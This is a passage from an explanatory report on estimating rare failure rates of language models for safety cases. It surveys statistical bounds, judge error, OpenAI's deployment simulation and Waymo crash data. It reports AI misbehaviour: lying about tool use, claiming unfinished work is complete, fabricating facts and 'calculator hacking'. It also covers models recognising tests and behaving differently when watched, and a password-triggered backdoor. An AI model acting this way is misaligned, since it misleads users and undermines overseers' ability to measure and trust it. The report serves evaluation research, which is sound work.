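*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the prompt, but its main method doesn't use sampling. Like BEAVER, the program adds up probabilities in the tree of possible replies, but it starts with the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. When the text on a branch is already harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch.

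The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm because it adds up the probabilities of different harmful replies. If the program misses some harmful replies, the bound is weaker but still correct.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B how to make an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and the model's ordinary level of randomness, the search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful reply. Sampling with the same budget produced no harmful replies, which gave a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 5.2%. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The upper bound is loose because it rests on only about 70 short replies, and a tester could tighten it with little extra compute by sampling more.

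Suppose a developer claims that the probability of harm on this prompt is at most one in 10,000. A lower bound of one in 1,000 would disprove the claim. A lower bound of 4 in 10 million would neither refute nor support it, because the true probability could still be 3%. To support the claim, the developer needs an upper bound of one in 10,000 or less. A lower bound can also be low because the search was poor, since a search that examined no outputs would give a lower bound of zero for even the most dangerous model.

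Any lower bound above zero refutes a claim that the model *never* gives such a reply, but that may not matter much. When Nazeri and colleagues made the same model's replies less random, the bound fell to about 4 in ten billion billion, a rate too low for any user to notice.

A tree can also provide an upper bound, as in BEAVER, if the program adds up the probabilities of harmless replies and subtracts the total from one. This is practical when a few replies account for most of the probability. For free-form answers of 128 tokens, the probability is spread over so many texts that a program would have difficulty finding enough of them to give a useful bound.

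The certainty also depends on how harm is defined. In an experiment about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, one reply that counted as harmful warned that hacking is illegal and then named a Python package for working with networks. A human reviewer might well have judged it harmless.

### From one prompt to many

The risk measured on one prompt can be a poor guide to the risk on a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated Phi-4's risk at about one in a million for a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, and at 19% for the riskiest rewrite of that question. The riskiest of 25 versions is necessarily an extreme case, but users phrase the same question in many ways, and attackers keep rephrasing until something works.

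*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) began work on the other random draw, the choice of prompt. Wu and Hilton removed chance from the reply by making the model always output its most probable next token, then asked how often a random prompt would produce one particular token. The prompts were strings of independently drawn tokens, for example from Python code or Spanish text. The models had only one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run 4.3 billion prompts to find the true rates. They picked target tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

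They compared importance sampling, applied to prompts, with activation extrapolation, which records the model's internal state on ordinary prompts and extrapolates to states that would produce the target token. The better version of activation extrapolation splits each internal state into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 observed states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This treats the two parts as independent, and multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards is unsafe because it relies on the same assumption.

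Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it has to find prompts that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A search could likewise fail on a model that an employee had secretly trained to respond to a password, so methods that look inside the model are worth developing further.

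*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero. In a safety case, that is about the worst possible error, since it looks like a perfect result. Wu and Hilton corrected the raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not know. The pairing method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Parulekar and Liu's method is usually less biased, but the pairing method can score better when an underestimate is much worse than an overestimate, as is surely true in a safety case.

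These results all concern single tokens from very small models. Wu and Hilton concede that a developer could filter out a single unwanted token, and that the behaviour people worry about involves long replies or actions in the outside world.

### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) combine the two draws in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure μ(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for a few hundred prompts, then forecast its highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

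The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln μ), which rises with μ. For many distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If one prompt in n has a score above ψ, then

ln(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

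Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln μ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln μ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third, a developer who has tried only 1,000 prompts can forecast that it will be 3.1 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, a chance of about 5%, and 2.0 for the riskiest in 100,000, about 13%.

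Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models of the time. For the riskiest prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse.

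These results are good for a forecast but poor for a bound, because the forecasts were too low 34% of the time and a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The test conditions were also favourable:

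- The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, and no attacker adapted to the model's replies.
- No forecast covered more than 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while a popular model receives billions of messages.
- Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific text or keyword, because the probability of *any* harmful reply takes many more samples to measure.

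Angell and colleagues address the last problem by putting their importance-sampling estimates into a similar forecast. They used a random 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests to forecast risks for the rest, and the forecast matched closely. But the set contained 25 versions of each request, so nearly every request in the remaining 70% had another version in the 30%. Forecasting the risk of a request on a new subject would be much harder.

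### Multiplying nested events

Most of these methods need the model's weights or its word probabilities, which an outside tester rarely has. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates rates on realistic conversations, also loses precision when events are very rare. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and replies. The probability it measures comes from variation in the prompts.

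RARETRAP breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. In one run, the rare event was a reply of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers sent 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the replies had at least 492 tokens. They made small changes to the prompts behind those replies, keeping only changes that left the reply above 492 tokens, until they had a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of that set had at least 1,022 tokens, and a third set raised the mark to 2,243. In the fourth set, 23.3% of the replies reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimate is

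0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233,

or about one in 4,300. Multiplication is valid here without any assumption of independence, because each factor is the probability of passing one mark given that the reply has passed the one before. The run took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of independent prompts would have produced about one such reply.

Eshra and colleagues applied RARETRAP to excessive length and endless repetition, which waste computing power but are not catastrophic. Both have a natural scale, so a reply of 2,000 tokens counts as partway to one of 6,000. Harm often has no such scale. Yang and colleagues point out that it is clear whether an agent has deleted important data, but there may be no obvious measure of how close it came to doing so.

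The prompts are also strings of 40 tokens, chosen at random with the help of a second, smaller language model, and they look little like ordinary messages. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. The choice of second model can change the result by up to a factor of 100. One Nvidia model gave overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9% of those built with a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn readers to treat the figures as reference measurements and "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". In four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the average RARETRAP estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range those comparisons cover.

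### How a judge's mistakes change a small rate

Each of these methods counts whatever its judge calls harmful. A judge can miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones. If TPR is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags, the reported rate will on average be

FPR + (TPR − FPR) · μ,

as Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula.

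*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take spoken input, compares a judge model's labels with human labels on 500 replies, which gives a realistic set of error rates. The judge missed 3 of the 186 replies that people called unsafe and flagged 43 of the 314 they called safe. The table applies these error rates, and some invented ones, to a million replies, of which 100 are harmful.

| Judge | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Reported rate |
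|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Misses half of harmful replies | 50 | 0 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Misses 90% of harmful replies | 10 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Misses half, and flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies | 50 | 1,000 | 1 in 950 |
| Has the error rates in *SARSteer* | 98 | 137,000 | 1 in 7 |

A judge that misses 90% of harmful replies makes the model look ten times as safe as it is. False alarms make the model look less safe, and their effect can be far larger because almost all replies are harmless. But they are easier to fix, since in the fourth row a person could read all 1,050 flagged replies and discard the 1,000 mistakes. The 50 missed replies are among nearly a million unflagged ones, and a person would have to read about 20,000 of those to find one.

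*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a sample labelled by people, then solving the formula for μ. Feng and colleagues design a test that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates, so that an unsafe model has only a small, chosen probability of passing. In their main example, they test whether a failure rate is below 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, the correction would need an extremely precise value for FPR. Just to show that FPR is below one in 100,000, people would have to label about 300,000 harmless replies, and the judge would have to make no mistakes on them.

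Error rates measured on one kind of reply may not apply to another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judge models are better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples from tests that attack the model. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, partly because attacks can produce distorted replies unlike those the judges learned from. If TPR and FPR are nearly equal, the reported rate hardly depends on μ, so no correction can recover μ.

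Searching for rare events makes some of these errors worse. In the first phishing example, an ordinary refusal has a probability of nearly 1 under the original model and one half under the altered model, so its weight is 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a harmful reply. If the judge wrongly flags a single refusal among the 1,000 replies, the estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 21 in 10,000.

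False alarms could also inflate the counts from 10,000 replies per request. A judge that flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 at random would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. Having people read the flagged replies would help for requests where the judge flagged only one or two.

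### What each method can reach

Of the methods below, only ordinary sampling gives an upper bound on the failure probability, and it needs the most samples.

| Method | What is random | Type of result | Access needed | Smallest rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Prompt, reply or both | Upper bound with a confidence level | Prompts and replies | About 3/n after n tests without a failure |
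| Wu and Hilton | Prompt | Estimate | Model weights | 1 in a billion, for single tokens from tiny models |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompt | Estimate | Model weights | 1 in a billion, for single tokens from tiny models |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompt and reply | Forecast, too low about a third of the time | Word probabilities, or many replies per prompt | The riskiest prompt in 90,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | Reply | Estimate | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 with a check; 5 in a trillion without |
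| Yang and colleagues | Reply | Estimate | Model weights | 1 in a billion, on small models |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Reply | Lower bound that is certain | Model weights | Lower bounds far below 1 in a billion |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt; also the reply for Claude and GPT models | Estimate | Prompts and replies | About 2 in 10,000, for overlong replies |

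## Observation: forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

A developer can check an estimated failure rate after release by counting the failures in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for OpenAI's GPT-5 series of models. The method, deployment simulation, takes its prompts from real conversations, so nobody has to guess what users will ask. A safety case needs estimates like these, which later evidence can show to be wrong.

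### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add them to the list.
4. Fix the instructions for a judge model and count how often each kind of misbehaviour appears. That rate is the forecast.
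5. After release, apply the same judge with the same instructions to the new model's real conversations.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare two phones and then to look up their current prices. The researchers would delete GPT-5.2's reply about the prices and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. If GPT-5.4 invented the prices and said it had looked them up, the judge would record one case of lying about tools.

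Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as claiming to have finished work it has not done.

The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the rules for scoring them on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which the team made without knowing the outcomes but not entirely before release. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

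The judge is the same before and after release, so a good match between forecast and outcome doesn't show that the judge is right. If it misses half of all harmful replies both times, the forecast can still look perfect. The researchers also left out OpenAI's business accounts, access through other companies' software, coding sessions, conversations with attachments, users who had not agreed to share their data, and temporary chats, which someone planning a crime might well prefer.

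### How close the forecasts came

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
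| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, compares forecast and observed rates for 20 categories in each of three releases, or 60 forecasts in all. The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

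The correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some categories are always far more common than others. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both fabricated facts more than 50 times as often as they gave unsafe replies about self-harm, and a forecaster who knew only roughly how common each category was would do well. Calculated from the published rates, the simulation's correlation for GPT-5.4 is about 0.88. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's gives about 0.87.

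Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this simple assumption, but overall it did not. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of cases, then averaged over the categories. The p-value was 0.66, so a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two thirds of the time. Common behaviours have the most influence on this score. The simulation gained a lot by correctly predicting that lies about tools would triple, but lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. An early version of the analysis looked better for the simulation (p = 0.20) because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The team corrected the error and reported it.

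The simulation did better on large changes. Where a rate moved by at least a factor of 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 categories. Across the three releases, it also predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of that set's six misses were on extremism, where it produced no unsafe replies from any model and so gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation is probably the better guide to direction, but the sample is small.

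The simulation predicted the rates themselves more accurately than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had to correct the comparison after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts they registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in these releases. Their automated search would have found it before release, in a simulation of GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, however, they forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate rose to 35.2.

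Chance is unlikely to explain the error. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replayed conversations, the judge flagged only about three cases, but the upper end of the 95% interval is still only 4.4 per 100,000. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, five were wrong by more than a factor of two, all of them too low.

One release with 20 related categories is too little evidence to tell how often an upper bound based on these forecasts would hold in future. Multiplying every forecast by four would have covered the observed rate in 19 of the 20 categories, but that doesn't justify 95% confidence in the rule. Multiplying GPT-5.2's rates by four would also have covered 19 of the 20.

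### Unrealistic simulation and changed inputs

Forecasts can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release. Write r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's users, r(5.4→5.4) for its simulated rate on conversations from its own users, and r(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

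r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the total error. The first bracket measures the effect of changed inputs, since only the conversations change. The second measures how unrealistic the simulation is, since the conversations come from the same release and only the surroundings change. The two errors can cancel, so if changed inputs halve the forecast and a faulty simulation doubles it, the forecast is right by accident.

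Most of the large errors came from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation was unrealistic mainly because they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. OpenAI points out that a developer can measure this kind of error by simulating a model that is already in use. This needs no data from the new model, so any developer who relies on a forecast should probably do it first.

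Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one session, and the files and websites will have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the forecast is about. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools.

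The researchers tested simulated tools on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The model simulating the tools had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids, where guessing would give 50%. This is a good result, but a more capable model might detect differences that this one missed.

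Changed inputs had a modest effect between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which people use in much the same way. A tougher test used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. With these old prompts, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Prompts two or three years old are therefore still somewhat useful, at least for ordinary chat.

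Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. In the median category, they varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next. OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. A failure probability measured in March may not hold in May, so a safety case that cites one should give the measurement dates.

### The smallest rate the study could detect

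Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate. To set that rate, they assumed their search would find any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one of them, which is 0.5% for each kind.

A behaviour with a rate of about 1 in 35,000 replies (2.86 per 100,000) would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and fewer than ten times with a probability of 0.5%. This is therefore the smallest rate the search could detect. The search found nothing new, but it is hard to put much weight on the assumption that it misses nothing, because the only evidence for that assumption is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

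The limit of 1 in 35,000 applies to the check after release. Before release, with about 200,000 replayed conversations, the same rule gives a limit of only 1 in 10,000. OpenAI states a lower limit for the method, 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replays would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time, so a developer might notice the behaviour but could not estimate its rate with any precision.

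### Tests that a model recognises

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. They also searched for any reasoning about how people oversee or score the model, which they call metagaming.

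| Source of the conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against developers) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
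| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Most clues that a conversation was a test were crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 classified as tests were mostly school assignments or users trying out the model.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. A monitoring model read GPT-5.2's reasoning and rated how much metagaming influenced each decision, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.05 in the simulation. These ratings are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, and they do not show what GPT-5.2 would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

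The effect on an estimated failure probability can be very large. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises, p₁ its failure probability when it does, and p₂ its failure probability when it doesn't. The test then measures

a · p₁ + (1 − a) · p₂.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and never fails when it suspects one, but fails one task in 1,000 otherwise. The tester will measure a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. In real use, where the model suspects a test only 5% of the time, the rate will be about 1 in 1,050. The measured rate is therefore about 95 times too low, and running more tests would make the tester more confident in it.

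Test recognition also reduces the effective sample size. A cautious reviewer who gives no credit for tests the model recognised would count only 300 out of 30,000 clean tests, which raises the upper bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. She would also have to work out which 300 to count. She may be too strict, because a model that can identify a test when asked may never think about it unprompted. Tests can also overstate the rate of misbehaviour, since a model that takes a scenario for a game may misbehave more than it would if it thought the scenario was real.

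Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem, because the model seems to suspect a test about as often in the simulation as in real use. But the researchers made this comparison by replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. A new model would continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable model might notice the change of style. Two of the three measures of suspicion also depend on the model writing its suspicions down. If future models reason less openly, low scores on those measures will be weaker evidence that the models don't suspect a test.

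### Driverless cars

Failures are much easier to define for cars than for language models, because a crash is a clear event and the miles driven can be counted. Even so, learning about the worst failures takes an enormous distance. Zhao and colleagues' starting figure of 275 million miles without a death comes from a 2016 calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, based on a US death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

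Waymo, a robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That nearly matches RAND's figure, but RAND's calculation requires zero deaths. Human drivers at the national rate would cause only about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo considers its mileage still too low for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes, so it compares more common events. The intervals below are calculated from the crash counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

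| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it rests on only three crashes. Earlier figures were even less precise. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analyzed 56.7 million miles and found 91% fewer crashes with airbag deployment at intersections, with an interval from 76% to 98%.

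Waymo's crash record is far better evidence than anyone has about severe harm from a language model, but the numbers depend on many choices about what to count. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. If an analyst counts each collision once for human drivers but counts every crashed robotaxi, human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet its reduction relative to human drivers is larger there (90% against 71%), because human drivers in San Francisco crash more than three times as often as those in Phoenix. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

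An independent check found a smaller reduction for a broader class of crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the American road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million miles up to 2024. It reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

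Before they could compare anything, the researchers had to clean the federal database, which contained hundreds of duplicates. It also included incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas human drivers don't report about half of their crashes. The researchers judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough to count. Counting car crashes therefore requires judgement too, although disputes about a dented bumper are easier to settle than disputes about a harmful AI reply. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage.

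The mileage also combines many versions of Waymo's software, because splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release, then uses the crash record to check whether that process has been working. The combined record supports the process, but it is weaker evidence for the safety of the latest version, which may have driven only a small part of the distance.

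### Using observed rates in a safety case

Observation works best for behaviours that happen often and for a new model that resembles the old one. In such cases, a developer's safety case could include a forecast, such as 200 lies about tools per 100,000 replies, and the errors of its past forecasts. The forecast would be easy to check within weeks. Including the old model's rate would also help a reviewer, since using that rate as the prediction for GPT-5.4 did as well overall as the forecast.

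Replaying an old model's conversations will show little about how a new model will behave when people use capabilities the old one lacked. If the old model could not plan a cyberattack, for example, few people will have asked it to. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method works when models' capabilities change suddenly.

The simulation also leaves out users' reactions. It keeps their messages fixed and replaces only the next reply, so it can't show users rephrasing a refused request, discovering a weakness or telling others about it. The researchers found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but they tested this on the ordinary mix of conversations, so the finding may not apply to attackers who change tactics after every refusal.

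Counting failures after release includes new requests and new tactics, but it exposes people to those failures. Waymo limited that exposure by opening its service one city at a time, starting with Phoenix in 2020. An AI developer could similarly release a model to 1% of its users and compare the observed failure rates with the forecast before releasing it more widely. For a service with a billion messages a day, that would still give ten million messages a day to sample from.

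A staged release would catch an error like the one for calculator hacking, but it would help little with catastrophes. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. If one such failure could kill thousands of people, it would be unacceptable to measure its rate by waiting for it to happen in real use. The developer then has to argue from indirect evidence that the rate is low enough, and someone has to judge how likely that argument is to be right.

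## Expert judgement: putting a probability on the argument itself

The probability that a safety argument is right is a credence, so people must judge it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, want every safety case to include this judgement alongside a statement of how safe the system is. An aircraft's safety case might conclude that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion hours, and its assessors might be 95% confident in that conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret 95% confidence as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

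There are too few past safety cases for frontier AI to check a probability that a safety argument is right. By the 3/p rule, it would take about 60 similar safety cases, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that such arguments are wrong less than one time in twenty. Assessors therefore break the argument into parts, judge each part, and use those judgements to calculate their confidence in the whole.

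### Soundness before numbers

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and assessing safety cases. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), they require assessors to decide whether an argument is sound before putting a probability on any of it. The argument has to work like a proof in ordinary language, so if all the claims supporting a higher claim are true, the higher claim must be true too. Bloomfield and Rushby reject steps in which the lower claims merely suggest the higher one, because a gap in the reasoning could hide a safety flaw.

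In the cyber safety case that Barrett and colleagues filled in with invented figures, the developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and they take the system offline within one day of finding that it is no longer safe. These limits guarantee a total of seven days only if no time passes between the stages. The developer has to state that condition as a separate "side-claim", which gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

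Evidence usually supports a safety claim in two steps. The developer might first report a measured result, such as a successful shutdown drill. She then has to argue that staff would also shut the system down in a real emergency, when doing so would cost the company money.

Bloomfield and Rushby say assessors can accept all this only after considering the objections so thoroughly that they expect no credible new information to change the decision. They have to refute every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt with negligible consequences. A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it.

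The cyber case would fail this test because it has several unresolved defeaters, so strictly, nobody should calculate a probability for it. Barrett and colleagues calculated one anyway to see how the calculation would work.

### The product and the sum of doubts

Suppose a claim C must be true if n parts S₁, …, Sₙ are all true, counting side-claims as parts. Let cᵢ be the assessor's confidence in Sᵢ, and dᵢ = 1 − cᵢ her doubt. Her confidence in C should be at least the probability that all the parts are true, which is

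P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁).

If the parts are independent, learning that one is true does not change the probability of the next. This gives the product rule:

confidence in C ≥ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

The sum-of-doubts rule makes no assumption about dependence. C can be false only if at least one part is false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

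doubt in C ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

If an argument has two parts, each 90% likely to be true, the product rule gives 81%, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 80%. The probability that both parts are true could be anything from 80%, if they are never false together, to 90%, if they are always false together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly state that adding the doubts is exact when the doubts are independent. Independent doubts sometimes coincide, and the sum counts those cases twice, so it is exact only if no two parts can be false at once.

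Unlike a set of safeguards that back each other up, an argument that needs every part is more likely to hold if its false parts tend to coincide, because one false part is enough to make it fail. The product rule is therefore too pessimistic when a single cause, such as a badly run safety team, could make several parts false. It is too optimistic when the parts compete, for example if money spent on monitoring leaves less for emergency drills.

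### Seven parts of a cyber safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to the claim about seven days. For each stage, they assumed one probability that the evidence supports the claim and another that a side-claim about the evidence is true, such as that the shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. The seventh part is the side-claim that no time passes between stages.

| Stage | Evidence supports the claim | Side-claim about the evidence | Product |
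|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the system offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The product rule gives about 20% confidence in the whole claim. The six doubts in the table already add up to 130%, so the sum of doubts supports no confidence in it.

They then asked how confident an assessor would have to be in each part to reach 95% overall. If all seven parts have the same confidence p, the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95, and the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95. Both give about 99.3%. An assessor who was 95% confident in each part would reach only 70% overall by the product rule and 65% by the sum of doubts.

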